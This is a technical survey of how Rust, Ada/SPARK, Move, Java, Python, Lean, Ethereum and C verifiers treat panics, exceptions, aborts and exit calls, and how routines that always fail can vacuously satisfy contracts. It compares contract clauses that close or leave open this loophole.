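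The programmer asks hax to prove panic freedom by adding a postcondition, even just `true`. This works because the specification that hax generates also requires the function to return a result instead of panicking, whereas under partial correctness every program satisfies `true`. In the terms of the previous section, the exceptional postcondition is `false`. The proof for the squaring function therefore fails until the programmer adds the precondition x < 16.

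Under this arrangement, a function with no postcondition gets no panic check of its own, so a successful build doesn't show whether the function can panic. When hax does generate a specification, it also generates a proof file that contains only the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean builds that file with a warning but no error, so someone who looks only for errors could mistake it for a finished proof.

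Aeneas, another tool that can translate Rust into Lean, works in a similar way. Its translated functions return a type called `Result`, and `ok y` means that the function returned y. For a function f with inputs a and b, the claim that f finishes without panicking is:

∃ y, f a b = ok y

This reads "there is some y that f returns". The square-root contract fits the same pattern:

∃ r, isqrt n = ok r and r·r ≤ n < (r+1)·(r+1)

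The panicking `isqrt` can't satisfy this, because it returns no r. But someone could easily write the theorem as "for every r, if isqrt n = ok r, then r·r ≤ n < (r+1)·(r+1)", which the panicking version satisfies vacuously. The tool models the panic correctly in both cases, so whether the theorem rules out the panic depends on how it is stated.

### One crate in four tools

In December 2025, Cryspen tried four of these tools on `gcd`, a published Rust library that computes greatest common divisors. Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate* covers only whether the library's functions finish without panicking, not whether their answers are right. The library implements two algorithms, each for several integer sizes. Euclid's algorithm repeatedly replaces the larger number with a remainder. The binary algorithm removes factors of two by shifting bits and subtracts the smaller number from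 the larger. Its risky step shifts a number by its count of trailing zeros. An 8-bit zero has eight trailing zeros, and shifting an 8-bit number by eight panics.

Euclid's algorithm was easy to verify with every tool. Hax and F* needed only an added measure showing that the second number shrinks on each pass. Verus needed the same measure and then accepted all the versions. Aeneas needed a short Lean proof with that measure, but no change to the Rust code.

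Kani needed either a bound on loop passes or a loop contract. With a bound of 15, the harness had to limit both inputs to numbers below 200, which covers most of the 8-bit range but almost none of the 64-bit range. With a loop contract, the invariant `true` was enough and Kani covered every input, but Kani no longer proved that the loop finishes.

The binary algorithm took more work, and most of the proofs ended up resting on unproved facts:

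- **hax with F\*.** Cryspen rewrote the loop because hax could not translate its original form. The F* library lacked the function that counts trailing zeros, so Cryspen declared it together with five facts about it, without proving them.
- **Verus.** Cryspen removed the two largest integer versions and two redundant lines of code, then inserted four assumptions. Verus reported no errors at that point. Cryspen went on to prove two of the assumptions and replaced the others with an axiom, a statement that Verus accepts without proof.
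- **Aeneas.** The Rust code stayed as it was, but the Lean files use `sorry` in place of two definitions and three theorems about bit operations.
- **Kani.** The loop contract needed only the invariant that one of the numbers is not zero. This proof adds no assumptions about bit operations, but it does not cover termination.

The missing facts are elementary. One is that shifting out the trailing zeros of a non-zero number does not produce zero. They are almost certainly true, and a more patient user could prove them. But the tools' final messages don't clearly distinguish assumed facts from proved ones. Verus printed "16 verified, 0 errors" while all four assumptions were still in place. Cryspen notes that the result holds only if those assumptions are true. Since Cryspen develops one of the tools and the study covers one small library, the study is better evidence about what each proof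 assumes than about which tool is easiest to use.

### Choosing what a panic means

SeaBMC is a bounded model checker that lets the user choose how to treat panics. It works on LLVM code, the low-level form that the Rust compiler produces before machine code. *A Tale of Two Case Studies* (Tafese, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2025) describes two modes. In PANIC-ERROR, any reachable panic is an error. In PANIC-ABORT, a panic ends the program's execution without an error, and the checker ignores whatever would have followed.

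PANIC-ABORT amounts to translating a panic as `assume false`, so the panicking `isqrt` would pass any check on its result. Tafese and colleagues offer the mode as a convenience that lets a user check what a data structure does on the runs that don't panic, without first working out which inputs to exclude. They took the idea from smart contracts, blockchain programs that often panic on purpose to abandon a bad transaction. The mode was also 2.4 times faster on average than the strict mode across 24 proofs, partly because one proof took 54 seconds with PANIC-ABORT but timed out after 30 minutes in the strict mode.

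The lenient mode can also prove that a panic must happen. One of the libraries has a fixed-size list that should panic if a program adds an element to it when it is full. The proof fills the list and adds one more element, with an error on the next line. If SeaBMC finds no way to reach that error, the call never returns. Tafese and colleagues say that Kani can't express that a particular call should panic.

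In their first study, Tafese and colleagues wrote 83 proofs about four small libraries and ran them in both SeaBMC and Kani. SeaBMC was usually about ten times faster. With a 30-minute limit, it timed out on one proof and Kani on five. Tafese and colleagues caution that the times are hard to compare fairly because the two tools divide up the work differently.

The second study used the strict mode on Winch, a compiler that turns WebAssembly programs into machine code. The Stellar blockchain was considering Winch for running its smart contracts. Hundreds of computers must run each contract with identical results, so a compiler panic on only some of those computers would be a serious problem. The team wrote 14 proofs covering about 3,300 lines in three person-months.

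To make those proofs manageable, the team removed Winch's parser and validator and replaced other parts, including its hash tables, with simplified stand-ins. They also had to restrict the starting states, because Winch's code relies on conditions that other components normally guarantee. Some of these conditions were undocumented, and the team discovered them from failed proofs. For example, SeaBMC found a panic for any pointer size other than 64 bits, so the team treated that size as a requirement of the compiler and fixed it in the proofs. The proofs therefore show that these parts of Winch don't panic if the rest of the compiler behaves as the team assumed. They also apply to a separate copy of the code, which someone has to update by hand when the original changes.

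### Asking the linker instead

The `no-panic` library checks for panics without a verifier. A programmer writes `#[no_panic]` above a function, and the program fails to build unless the compiler can show that the function never panics. The trick, which no-panic's *#[no_panic]* credits to an earlier library, uses the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into a finished program:

1. The attribute adds a hidden object to the function. The object's clean-up code refers to a symbol that doesn't exist.
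2. If the function could panic, Rust must keep that clean-up code for use during unwinding.
3. If the optimiser works out that no panic is possible, it deletes the clean-up code, and the reference disappears with it.
4. If the reference is still there, the linker can't find the symbol and reports an error that names the function.

This takes only one line, but the result depends on how well the compiler optimises the code, so a function can pass in an optimised build and fail in a debug build. The documentation of the earlier library, *Don't panic!()*, warns that a programmer may know that some code is unreachable when the compiler can't prove it. Compiler updates can also make optimisation worse. In a forum post, ZhekaS (2026) links to a report of one such update and describes standard-library functions that bring in unnecessary panic code.

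The result also depends on the rest of the program. The documentation's example is a function that removes the first byte of a string. A program that passes it ordinary text builds, but a program that passes the same function a string starting with an emoji does not, because the emoji takes up several bytes and Rust panics if the cut falls inside it. A verifier would instead require a precondition on the function and check each call against it.

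The attribute can miss panics in two situations. The check happens only when the linker runs, so building a library on its own or running `cargo check` detects nothing. The attribute also has no effect in a build that aborts on panic, because such a build doesn't unwind. A developer who wants to ship an aborting build has to test an unwinding one first.

| Tool | Default treatment of panics | How to demand panic freedom | What remains trusted or unproved |
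|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | Rejects reachable panics, though a signature may allow unwinding | Leave `allow_panic` off; add `no_unwind` so that callers can rely on it | Assumptions and axioms; unverified code; callers outside the proof |
| hax with F* | Rejects code that might panic | Nothing to add | Facts declared without proof; callers outside the proof |
| hax with Lean | Accepts code that might panic | Add a postcondition, even `true`, and prove it | Any `sorry` left in the proof |
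| Kani | Reports a reachable panic as a failed check | Write a harness that covers every permitted input | The harness's assumptions; termination without a bound or measure; threads and foreign code |
| Aeneas | Turns a panic into a possible result | Prove that some `ok` result exists | Any `sorry`; the wording of the theorem |
| Creusot | Rejects code that might panic | Nothing to add | Functions marked `trusted`; termination unless requested |
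| Prusti | Rejects code that might panic | Keep the default checks on | Termination; any check turned off |
| SeaBMC | Depends on the chosen mode | Choose PANIC-ERROR | Simplified stand-ins; starting conditions; loops beyond the bound |
| no-panic | Ignores functions without the attribute | Add `#[no_panic]` and link a build that unwinds | The optimiser; termination |

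## Contracts for exceptions and aborts

Most of the Rust verifiers treat a reachable panic as a mistake. That is too strict when an exception is the agreed response to bad input, as when a parser raises one because it found a letter instead of a digit. Some languages therefore let programmers list permitted exceptions or aborts in the contract, each with a condition, which expresses Leino's second postcondition in contract syntax. That condition determines whether the contract rules out a routine that always raises an exception or aborts. If the programmer writes no condition, SPARK forbids exceptions, while the Move Prover permits aborts.

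### SPARK forbids exceptions unless the contract lists them

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada, and GNATprove is its verifier. According to AdaCore's *Subprogram Contracts*, a run of a verified routine can end in one of these ways:

- It returns normally and the postcondition holds.
- It raises an exception and the exceptional contract holds.
- It runs out of stack or heap memory.
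- It never terminates, where the termination contract allows that.

Newer versions add a separate contract for exit calls.

Before release 24, GNATprove tried to prove that no run reached a `raise` statement, much as the Rust verifiers do for a panic. AdaCore's *SPARK, Beyond Normal Termination* (2023) gives several reasons for changing this. The old rules were inconsistent. If nobody had asked for a termination proof, GNATprove silently accepted an endless loop, but it rejected a call to a non-returning procedure that contained the same loop. Users also wanted to verify defensive code that raises exceptions and the handlers that recover from them. And Ada's standard library reports many problems through exceptions. Preconditions can replace some of these exceptions, but they can hardly replace those for file operations, which depend on things SPARK doesn't model precisely.

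Release 24 introduced two contract clauses, `Exceptional_Cases` and `Always_Terminates`. The first lists the exceptions that a procedure may pass to its caller, each with its own exceptional postcondition. A procedure in Ada has no return value, but it can hand back results through `out` parameters, so the square root becomes:

```ada
procedure Isqrt (N : Natural; R : out Natural) with
  Post              => Is_Root (N, R),
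  Exceptional_Cases => (No_Root => N > 100);
```

`Is_Root` stands for the two inequalities, computed with unbounded integers so that the contract cannot overflow. The body that stops only above 100 passes verification, and the one that always stops fails, as with Leino's rule. If the author deletes the last line, both bodies fail. AdaCore's *SPARK 24 Release Notes* give the default as `others => False`, where `others` means any exception not already named.

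An ordinary SPARK function cannot have this clause because it must always return normally. SPARK has this rule because contracts can call functions. AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* describes a contract as infeasible if, for some permitted input, no output satisfies the postcondition. A verified routine can have an infeasible contract only if it might not return normally. If a function that always raises an exception could have the postcondition `false`, GNATprove might rely on `false` wherever the function was used, which could invalidate the proof of every routine that calls it. Programmers can, however, mark a function as having side effects. GNATprove then treats it like a procedure, and contracts may not call it.

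### How the two postconditions work together

AdaCore's main example, `Parse_Natural`, turns a string into a number. Its ordinary postcondition requires the string to be non-empty and to contain only digits, and the result to be the number they spell. Its exceptional contract has three entries:

| Exception | What must be true when the procedure raises it |
|---|---|
| `Empty_Input` | the string is empty |
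| `Unexpected_Char` | some character is not a digit |
| `Overflow` | the number is too large for the result type |

The exceptional postconditions prevent the procedure from rejecting a valid string, and the ordinary postcondition prevents it from accepting an invalid one such as "12x", because no normal return on that string could satisfy that postcondition. The vacuous satisfaction is deliberate here, as it is in the out-of-range case of Verus' `get`.

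A caller can still guarantee a normal return. AdaCore shows two functions that call `Parse_Natural`. One catches every exception and returns an empty option. The other has no handler, but its precondition requires a valid string, and GNATprove uses the exceptional postconditions to prove that no exception can occur.

Exceptional postconditions can also describe the state a handler will find. In another of AdaCore's examples, a procedure adds 1 to every element of an array and raises `Overflow` if an element is already at its maximum. The exceptional postcondition requires a global variable, `Index`, to hold the position of such an element. A body that always raised `Overflow` would fail verification, because an array of zeros has no such element.

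This permission covers only exceptions from explicit `raise` statements. AdaCore tried a version of the array procedure without the overflow test, under the contract `Constraint_Error => True`, which names the exception Ada raises when an addition overflows. GNATprove still reported the possible overflow and warned that the exceptional case was unreachable. So a SPARK author can't use an exceptional contract to excuse an accidental run-time error, but can use one to permit a deliberate `raise`, which is what someone avoiding the task would write.

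### Always_Terminates and Exit_Cases

By default, GNATprove proves that functions terminate but checks only partial correctness for procedures. The `Always_Terminates` clause requires a termination proof, optionally under a condition on the inputs. It uses "terminates" in the weak sense that a run only has to end. AdaCore's *Subprograms*, a chapter of the SPARK reference manual, counts a routine as complete when it returns normally, raises an exception or exits the whole program, so an `Isqrt` that always raises an exception satisfies `Always_Terminates`.

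`Exit_Cases`, which AdaCore's *SPARK 26 Release Notes* announced, specifies how a routine must end for each kind of input. For the square root, an author could add:

```ada
Exit_Cases => (N <= 100 => Normal_Return,
               others   => (Exception_Raised => No_Root))
```

The other possible endings are an unspecified exception and a program exit. `Exceptional_Cases` permits an exception for N = 200 but doesn't require one, so a procedure that returns 14 is also correct. This `Exit_Cases` clause makes returning 14 an error.

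The clause has two gaps that an author has to close elsewhere. Its conditions must not overlap, but they don't have to cover every input, and the clause doesn't restrict an input that matches none of them. The clause also applies only when a run ends, so an `Isqrt` that loops forever for N ≤ 100 doesn't violate it. Only `Always_Terminates` would catch the loop.

### The Move Prover permits aborts unless the contract excludes them

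Move is a language for smart contracts, which often control money. It began in Facebook's Libra project, later renamed Diem, and several other blockchains now use it, including Aptos. The language's verifier, the Move Prover, translates code and its specification into Boogie, an intermediate language.

A Move function can abort through an explicit `abort` or a failed `assert!`, or because of an error such as an overflow. Aptos' *Move Specification Language* limits the `ensures` clause to runs that terminate successfully, meaning that they do not abort. Aborts have their own clauses and settings:

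- **`aborts_if P`** states when the function aborts. If there are several such clauses, the prover joins them with "or".
- **`aborts_with`** lists the error codes with which the function may abort. It restricts the code but not the circumstances, much like a `throws` clause in Java.
- **`aborts_if_is_partial`** weakens `aborts_if`. If A is the combined condition, the prover normally requires the function to abort if and only if A holds. With this setting, it requires only that the function aborts whenever A holds, so the function may also abort at other times.
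- **`aborts_if_is_strict`** adds `aborts_if false` to every function that has no `aborts_if` clause of its own.

If a function has no abort condition and the strict setting is off, its abort behaviour is unspecified, so it may abort on any input without the prover reporting an error.

Aptos' running example is a counter stored at a blockchain address. The honest `increment` function adds 1 to it. The version below has the same postcondition, but its body only aborts:

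```move
module 0x42::m {
    struct Counter has key { value: u8 }

    public fun increment(a: address) {
        abort 1
    }

    spec increment {
        ensures global<Counter>(a).value
             == old(global<Counter>(a)).value + 1;
    }
}
```

The postcondition requires the counter at address `a` to be one higher than before. The prover accepts this function because no run terminates successfully. Adding `aborts_if false` makes the prover reject it, because that clause requires the function never to abort. But the prover then also rejects the function that does increment the counter, since it has to abort if there is no counter at the address or if the counter is already 255, the largest 8-bit value.

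The right specification lists those two conditions. Aptos' *Move Prover User Guide* shows what happens if the author remembers only the missing counter: the prover reports an abort that none of the clauses covers and gives a counter at 255 as the example. Following Aptos' definitions, the two bodies fare like this:

| Abort specification | Honest `increment` | `increment` that only aborts |
|---|---|---|
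| none | accepted | accepted |
| none, with `aborts_if_is_strict` | rejected | rejected |
| `aborts_if false` | rejected | rejected |
| no counter at `a` | rejected | rejected |
| no counter at `a`, with `aborts_if_is_partial` | accepted | accepted |
| no counter at `a`, or value is 255 | accepted | rejected |
| `aborts_if true` | rejected | accepted |

Only the complete list of conditions accepts the function that does the intended work and rejects the one that always aborts. The partial setting is risky because an always-aborting function then satisfies every possible `aborts_if` clause. Even `aborts_if false` has no effect in this setting, because under Aptos' formula it means "if false, then the function aborts", which is true of any function.

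In the original version of the prover, which Zhong, Cheang and colleagues describe in *The Move Prover*, the translation into Boogie uses a variable called `$abort_flag` that starts as false and becomes true when an instruction aborts. An `aborts_if` condition produces two obligations. The flag must be true at the end if the condition holds, and it must be false if the condition doesn't hold. The second obligation, which the partial setting removes, catches the function that only aborts.

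### Why rollback makes the default reasonable

Verifiers for conventional languages report run-time errors as bugs. Zhong and colleagues explain that an abort in Move is the standard way to refuse an illegal transaction, such as one the sender has no authority to make, so it isn't necessarily an error. An abort cancels the whole transaction and leaves the blockchain's state unchanged, apart from the fee for the computation already done.

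*Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* (Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2021) includes a payment function that takes money from the sender's account and then adds it to the recipient's. If the recipient's balance would overflow, the second step aborts. Rollback then returns the money, which would otherwise disappear, to the sender's account. According to Movement Labs' documentation, aborts apply to the whole transaction, with no recovery from a partial failure, so no code can catch the abort and continue with the payment half done. The danger that leads Verus to forbid unwinding while an invariant is open therefore doesn't arise.

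Preconditions are also less useful on a blockchain, because anyone can call a public function and an unverified caller doesn't have to prove that they hold. Aptos therefore advises against `requires` in public interfaces and recommends `aborts_if`. *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny* (2022) addresses the same problem by moving each precondition into a check at the start of the method. Ordinary postconditions then specify when the method must not abort and state that an aborted call leaves the balances unchanged.

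Rollback protects the existing state, but it doesn't give users the service they asked for. Zhong and colleagues mention smart-contract bugs that let thieves take large sums and others that made large sums inaccessible. A withdrawal function that always aborts can't send money to a thief, but it could lock users' money in the contract forever.

Developers can also use aborts to make a failing proof succeed. In the Libra code, the prover rejected a payment function whose postcondition required the payer's balance to fall by the amount paid, because the balance didn't change when the payer and the recipient were the same account. The developers added an assertion that aborts in that case, and the postcondition then held. This was sensible because paying yourself achieves nothing, but the same edit would work wherever a postcondition fails. The square-root routine that guesses 3 and panics if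 the guess is wrong passes a partial-correctness check in the same way.

### Writing and checking abort conditions

A complete abort specification can be long. Dill and colleagues report that a transaction in the Diem code could typically abort under dozens of conditions, many of them inherited from functions it called. The partial setting removes the need to list them all, but Aptos warns that a later code change could add unwanted aborts that pass verification silently. It recommends against the setting for finished public functions.

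An abort can also exist only in the prover's model. CertiK's *The Move Prover Quality Assurance of Formal Verification* describes an audit of a function that creates a new coin and stores the right to mint it. The prover accepted the postcondition that the owner had this right. As a test, CertiK changed the code to destroy the right instead, and the prover still accepted that postcondition, as well as `ensures false`.

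The cause was one line in the specification of an Aptos library function. That function returns the address of the module that defines a coin, but the prover's specification language couldn't express this at the time, so the specification gave the address as always 0. CertiK's function first checked that its caller had the address 0x1234, and the library then checked that the caller's address matched the coin's. In the prover's model the coin's address was 0, so the second check failed and every run aborted, although the real function worked. CertiK confirmed the diagnosis by showing that the prover accepted `aborts_if true`. An accurate abort condition on CertiK's function would have exposed the problem from the start, because the prover would have found aborts that the condition didn't cover.

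CertiK now routinely uses two prover options. One looks for contradictory assumptions, and the other treats a function that always aborts as a contradiction of this kind. CertiK cautions that some contradictions go undetected even with both options. Aptos has since corrected the library's specification.

Language models can do some of the work of writing abort clauses. *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (Fu, Xu and Kim, 2025) describes MSG, a tool that generates specifications from existing Move code. Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, MSG produced specifications that the prover could verify for 300 of 357 functions in Aptos' core code. For aborts, MSG first uses the prover to check whether `aborts_if false` holds. If it doesn't, a specialised agent searches the code for ways it can abort. Across the whole test, MSG found 86 `aborts_if` clauses that the expert-written specifications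 lacked.

But a specification derived from the code describes what the code does, whether or not that behavior was intended. For the `increment` that always aborts, the accurate clause is `aborts_if true`, and the prover would accept it. The clause makes the problem easy to see, but someone still has to read it and object.

### Java, Python, Lean and Ethereum contracts

JML, a specification language for Java, has a `signals` clause for exceptional postconditions. The clause `signals (IllegalArgumentException e) n > 100` means that if the method throws this exception, n must be above 100. It doesn't require the method to throw the exception whenever n is above 100. A JML contract can also specify `normal_behavior`, which forbids exceptions whenever the precondition holds.

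Nagini, a verifier for type-annotated Python programs, uses `Exsures` in the same way, with an exception type and a condition. Like SPARK, it reports an error if a function can raise an exception that its contract doesn't declare.

In Lean's program logic, the postcondition of a program that can throw exceptions has one part for the returned value and another for exceptions. The notation `⇓ r => Q` sets the exception part to false, so the program must return an r that satisfies Q. The notation `⇓? r => Q` sets that part to true, so Q matters only if the program returns. A square root function that always throws an exception satisfies the second version for any Q, but it satisfies the first only if its precondition can never hold.

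The Certora Prover checks rules about smart contracts, mainly on Ethereum, where an abort with rollback is called a revert. When a rule makes a plain call to a function, the prover discards the runs in which the function reverts. A rule that calls `increment` and then asserts that the counter has gone up therefore holds vacuously if `increment` always reverts. Certora has a separate vacuity check for such rules. To reason about reverts directly, a rule can add `@withrevert` to the call and then test the variable `lastReverted`. If the rule asserts that `lastReverted` is false for inputs on which the function should work, a function that always reverts fails the rule.

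### When the exceptional postcondition is true

An author can write every kind of clause and still leave the loophole open. This SPARK contract has a full postcondition, an exceptional contract and a termination requirement:

```ada
procedure Isqrt (N : Natural; R : out Natural) with
  Post              => Is_Root (N, R),
  Exceptional_Cases => (others => True),
  Always_Terminates;
```

A body that raises an exception immediately satisfies all of it, `Always_Terminates` included. The honest body passes too, so the verifier's result doesn't distinguish them. Each of the other tools has an equivalent:

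| Tool | Accepts a routine that always stops | Rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| SPARK | `Exceptional_Cases => (others => True)` | no `Exceptional_Cases` clause |
| Move Prover | no abort clause, or a partial one | a complete `aborts_if` condition |
| JML | `signals (Exception e) true`, if no other clause forbids the exception | `normal_behavior` |
| Nagini | `Exsures(Exception, True)` | no `Exsures` clause |
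| Lean | `⇓? r => Q` | `⇓ r => Q` |
| Certora Prover | a plain call | `@withrevert`, then an assertion that `lastReverted` is false |

The last column assumes that the routine has at least one permitted input on which it ought to return.

An exceptional postcondition prevents an exception on a given input only if the routine cannot make it true for that input. The condition N > 100 prevents one for N = 10, because N doesn't change. The array procedure's condition prevents one for an array of zeros, because no value of `Index` would satisfy it. A condition that already holds when the routine starts doesn't prevent an exception, and searching contracts for the word `True` would find only the obvious cases of this.

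AdaCore's 2023 article contains a realistic contract with this weakness. Its procedure `Retry_Connect_Socket` tries to open a network connection up to `Try_Num` times, or indefinitely if `Try_Num` is 0. The precondition requires the socket to be unconnected. After a normal return it must be connected. The procedure must terminate unless `Try_Num` is 0, and it may raise `Socket_Error` only if `Try_Num` is not 0 and the socket is still unconnected. AdaCore's implementation does make the attempts, and GNATprove verifies it. But this body would satisfy the same contract:

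```ada
if Try_Num = 0 then
   loop
      null;
   end loop;
else
   raise Socket_Error;
end if;
```

It never contacts the network. If `Try_Num` is 0, the contract allows the endless loop. Otherwise the socket is unconnected when the exception occurs, as the contract requires, because it was unconnected at the start.

The square root is easier to protect because whether it can succeed depends only on N, so its contract can forbid exceptions altogether or limit them to particular inputs. The inputs to the socket procedure don't determine whether a remote server will answer, so its contract has to allow failure on any call with a limited number of tries. To exclude the lazy body for those calls, the contract would have to describe the work as well as the outcome. For example, each call to the underlying connection procedure could increase a counter that exists only for the proof, and the exceptional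 postcondition could require that counter to have risen by `Try_Num`.

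## Exit calls and functions declared never to return

A contract that forbids every exception may still allow a square root function in C or Rust to call `exit`, because neither the ordinary postcondition nor the exceptional one applies to a run that ends the process. The contract of `exit` determines what a verifier can prove after such a call.

The C standard's section on *The exit function* calls the result "normal program termination". This is a fair description of what happens to the process, because `exit` runs the registered exit handlers, writes out buffered data and closes open files. The term can mislead, though, because the routine that called `exit` never returns and so terminates abnormally.

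### Why `exit` has the postcondition `false`

Consider a program that checks its input before taking a square root:

```c
if (n < 0)
    exit(1);
r = isqrt(n);
```

`isqrt` requires n ≥ 0, and the call to it is safe because a run with a negative n exits before reaching it. To prove this, the verifier needs a contract for `exit` that rules out a normal return. In ACSL, the specification language of the C verifier Frama-C, this contract is usually written `ensures \false`, the same condition that the Larch/C++ manual gives for `abort`. It means that `exit` doesn't return, which is true of any working `exit`.

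Without the postcondition `ensures \false` on `exit`, correct programs can fail to verify. In a 2009 exchange on the Frama-C-discuss mailing list, a user had given `exit` a body but no contract. Frama-C's tools analysed the caller using only the empty contract, so they had to assume that execution might continue after the call. Adding `ensures \false` solved the problem.

Frama-C can also use the compiler attribute `noreturn`, which system headers put on `exit`, to determine that a function never returns, as Yakobowski (2013) explained on the same list. Debian's *exit.res.oracle* (2022), the expected output of a Frama-C test, shows what happens without such a declaration. One function in the test ends a branch with the standard `quick_exit`, and Frama-C adds nothing after the call. Another ends a branch with `unknown_exit`, whose name suggests that it exits but which is not declared never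 to return. Frama-C inserts an assertion of `\false` after that call, which is provable only if execution never gets past the call.

Rust expresses the same fact as a type. Its `exit` has the return type `!`, called the never type. This type has no values, so a function with this return type cannot return normally. Rust accepts an expression of type `!` wherever a value is required, just as any claim follows from `false`, so a call to `exit` can replace the body of `isqrt` as `panic!` did.

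The Rust compiler rejects a function with return type `!` if its body could reach its end. But the `!` on `exit` shows only that `exit` itself never returns. An `isqrt` that calls `exit` on every input can keep the return type `i64`, so its signature is the same as that of a version that returns the square root.

### A square root that exits

Here is the square root in C, with its contract in ACSL:

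```c
/*@ requires n >= 0;
    ensures \result * \result <= n
         && n < (\result + 1) * (\result + 1);
*/
int isqrt(int n)
{
    exit(0);
    return 0;
}
```

The proof of the `ensures` clause goes like this:

1. On entry, the verifier knows that n ≥ 0.
2. `exit` has no precondition, so the call itself leaves nothing to prove.
3. After the call, the verifier adds the postcondition of `exit` to the known facts. It now has n ≥ 0 and `false`.
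4. The next line returns 0, so the postcondition of `isqrt` becomes 0 ≤ n and n < 1. This is wrong for n = 10.
5. The obligation, however, is "if n ≥ 0 and `false`, then 0 ≤ n and n < 1". Its hypothesis can never be true, so the obligation holds.

Returning −7 instead of 0 would make no difference. Nor would an assertion that 1 equals 2, placed between the call and the return.

### A true contract and a false axiom

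Contradictory axioms also let a verifier prove anything, but the consequences are worse. In *ACSL*, Baudin, Cuoq and colleagues (2022) give the example of a sign function with two axioms. One makes the sign 1 for every x ≥ 0 and the other makes it −1 for every x ≤ 0, so at x = 0 they imply that 1 = −1. With these axioms in the file, a verifier could accept an `isqrt` that always returns 0. A caller who asked for the square root of 10 would then receive 0, even though the verified contract excludes that result.

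The version that exits never gives a caller a wrong root. Everything the verifier concluded about the code after the call to `exit` is vacuously true, because no run reaches that code. Testing could expose the bad axiom by producing a wrong answer, but it could never catch `exit` violating its contract. Frama-C's run-time checker does test that contract. The code it generates, which appears in a change to Frama-C's library, follows the call to `exit` with an assertion that would always fail, but the program never reaches the assertion if `exit` works.

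The remedies therefore differ. A contradictory axiom has to be removed. The mistake in `isqrt` is that its specification allowed it to call `exit`, so the specification has to forbid the call. Weakening the contract of `exit` instead would only break the input check at the start of this section, where `exit` is useful.

### The `exits` clause in ACSL

ACSL's `ensures` clause applies only to normal returns. For runs that end the whole program, Baudin and colleagues provide a separate clause, `exits`, in which `\exit_status` stands for the exit code. Their full contract for `exit` is:

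```c
/*@ terminates \true;
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \false;
    exits \exit_status == status;
*/
void exit(int status);
```

The `assigns` clause limits which memory the function may change. Unlike `ensures`, it still applies when the program exits, so it protects the data that exit handlers may read.

An author can add an `exits` clause to `isqrt` too. The clause works like an exceptional postcondition, and its condition decides which exits pass:

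| Clause in the contract of `isqrt` | Exits it allows |
|---|---|
| `exits \true` | any exit, on any input |
| `exits \exit_status != 0` | any exit that reports an error |
| `exits \old(n) > 100` | exits on inputs above 100 |
| `exits \false` | none |

With `exits \false`, the verifier has to prove that `isqrt` never reaches the call to `exit`. The body above fails verification because it calls `exit` on every input.

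ACSL can also specify how a function must end for each input. Baudin and colleagues give the example of `may_exit`, which returns if its argument `cond` is non-zero and otherwise stores a value and exits with code 1. Its contract has one case for non-zero `cond`, where `exits \false` means the function can't exit, and another for zero, where `ensures \false` means it can't return. For the square root, the single case n ≥ 0 with `exits \false` is enough.

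If a function with a body has no `exits` clause, Frama-C's generator for missing clauses adds `exits \false`. A specification meant for several tools, or several versions of one tool, should still state the clause explicitly.

By default, an ACSL function must terminate on every permitted input. The manual's contract for `exit` has `terminates \true`, so ending the process counts as terminating. Frama-C's library header instead gives `exit` the clause `terminates \false`, and Frama-C applies the same clause by default to any `noreturn` function without a termination clause. Under the library's contract, a caller that must terminate has to be proved never to reach `exit`, so the termination check can reject the exiting `isqrt` even if its contract has `exits \true`. The manual's termination clause does not provide this protection.

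### No_Return and Program_Exit in SPARK

In Ada, the aspect `No_Return` marks a procedure that never returns normally. According to the Ada Rapporteur Group's *Nonreturning Subprograms*, if the body of such a procedure reaches its end, the program raises `Program_Error` instead of continuing after the call. In SPARK, GNATprove also proves that the body can't return, though the body may raise an exception, loop forever or call another routine that never returns.

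`No_Return` marks a routine that never returns, but other routines can still call it. Since release 24, GNATprove no longer rejects every reachable call to such a routine. According to AdaCore's user guide, a procedure verified only for partial correctness may exit the whole program by calling the library routine `OS_Exit`.

SPARK 26 added `Program_Exit`, which marks a routine that may end the program and can give a condition that must hold when it does. With it, an author can allow the square root to exit only for large inputs:

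```ada
procedure Stop with
  No_Return,
  Program_Exit,
  Exceptional_Cases => (others => False);

procedure Isqrt (N : Natural; R : out Natural) with
  Post         => Is_Root (N, R),
  Program_Exit => N > 100;
```

`Stop` needs its last line because a `No_Return` procedure may raise any exception by default, as AdaCore points out. The `Program_Exit` in `Stop` has no condition, which is the same as the condition `True`.

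If `Isqrt` calls `Stop` only when N is above 100, the call meets the contract. If it calls `Stop` on every input, the proof fails because GNATprove has to prove N > 100 even when N = 10. Deleting the last line of `Isqrt`'s contract forbids exit, because AdaCore's rules then require GNATprove to prove that no call in `Isqrt` ends the program. Writing `Program_Exit` with no condition permits exit on every input.

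As with `Exceptional_Cases`, an ordinary SPARK function can't have a `Program_Exit` aspect. The aspect has no effect on the compiled program, so if unverified code violates the procedure's precondition, nothing checks at run time that an exit was allowed.

### Rust, Verus and JML

Rust's type system can't declare that a function returning `i64` never exits the process, so a verifier for Rust has to add that guarantee. Verus rejects calls to library functions for which it has no specification, so a verified `isqrt` can't call Rust's `exit` unless someone supplies a specification for it. If a programmer supplies one with the postcondition `false` and no precondition, `isqrt` can call `exit`, and Verus can prove anything after the call.

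Verus' `no_unwind` clause doesn't prevent this, because exiting the process doesn't unwind the stack. To forbid exit, a project can give the exit routine the precondition `false`, as Verus' library does for its panic routine. But that precondition applies to every verified caller, including a main program with a good reason to exit after reading bad input. ACSL's `exits` and SPARK's `Program_Exit` let the author decide for each routine whether it may exit.

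JML's `diverges` clause specifies when a Java method may neither return nor throw an exception. The natural contract for `System.exit` combines `diverges true` with `ensures false`, and also rules out exceptions if the method can't throw any. Ordinary methods default to `diverges false`, which forbids both endless loops and exits, provided the tool checks the clause.

### Foreign functions

A verifier usually can't analyze the body of a function written in another language, so it has to rely on the function's contract. The contract can be wrong in two ways, only one of which can make the verifier produce a wrong answer.

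Suppose a C library function `fast_sqrt` has the correct square-root postcondition but exits when it runs short of memory. The postcondition is still true, because every root the function returns is right. But if the contract also says that the function never exits, that claim is false. A Rust or SPARK routine that calls `fast_sqrt` may then exit even though it has a proof that it never does.

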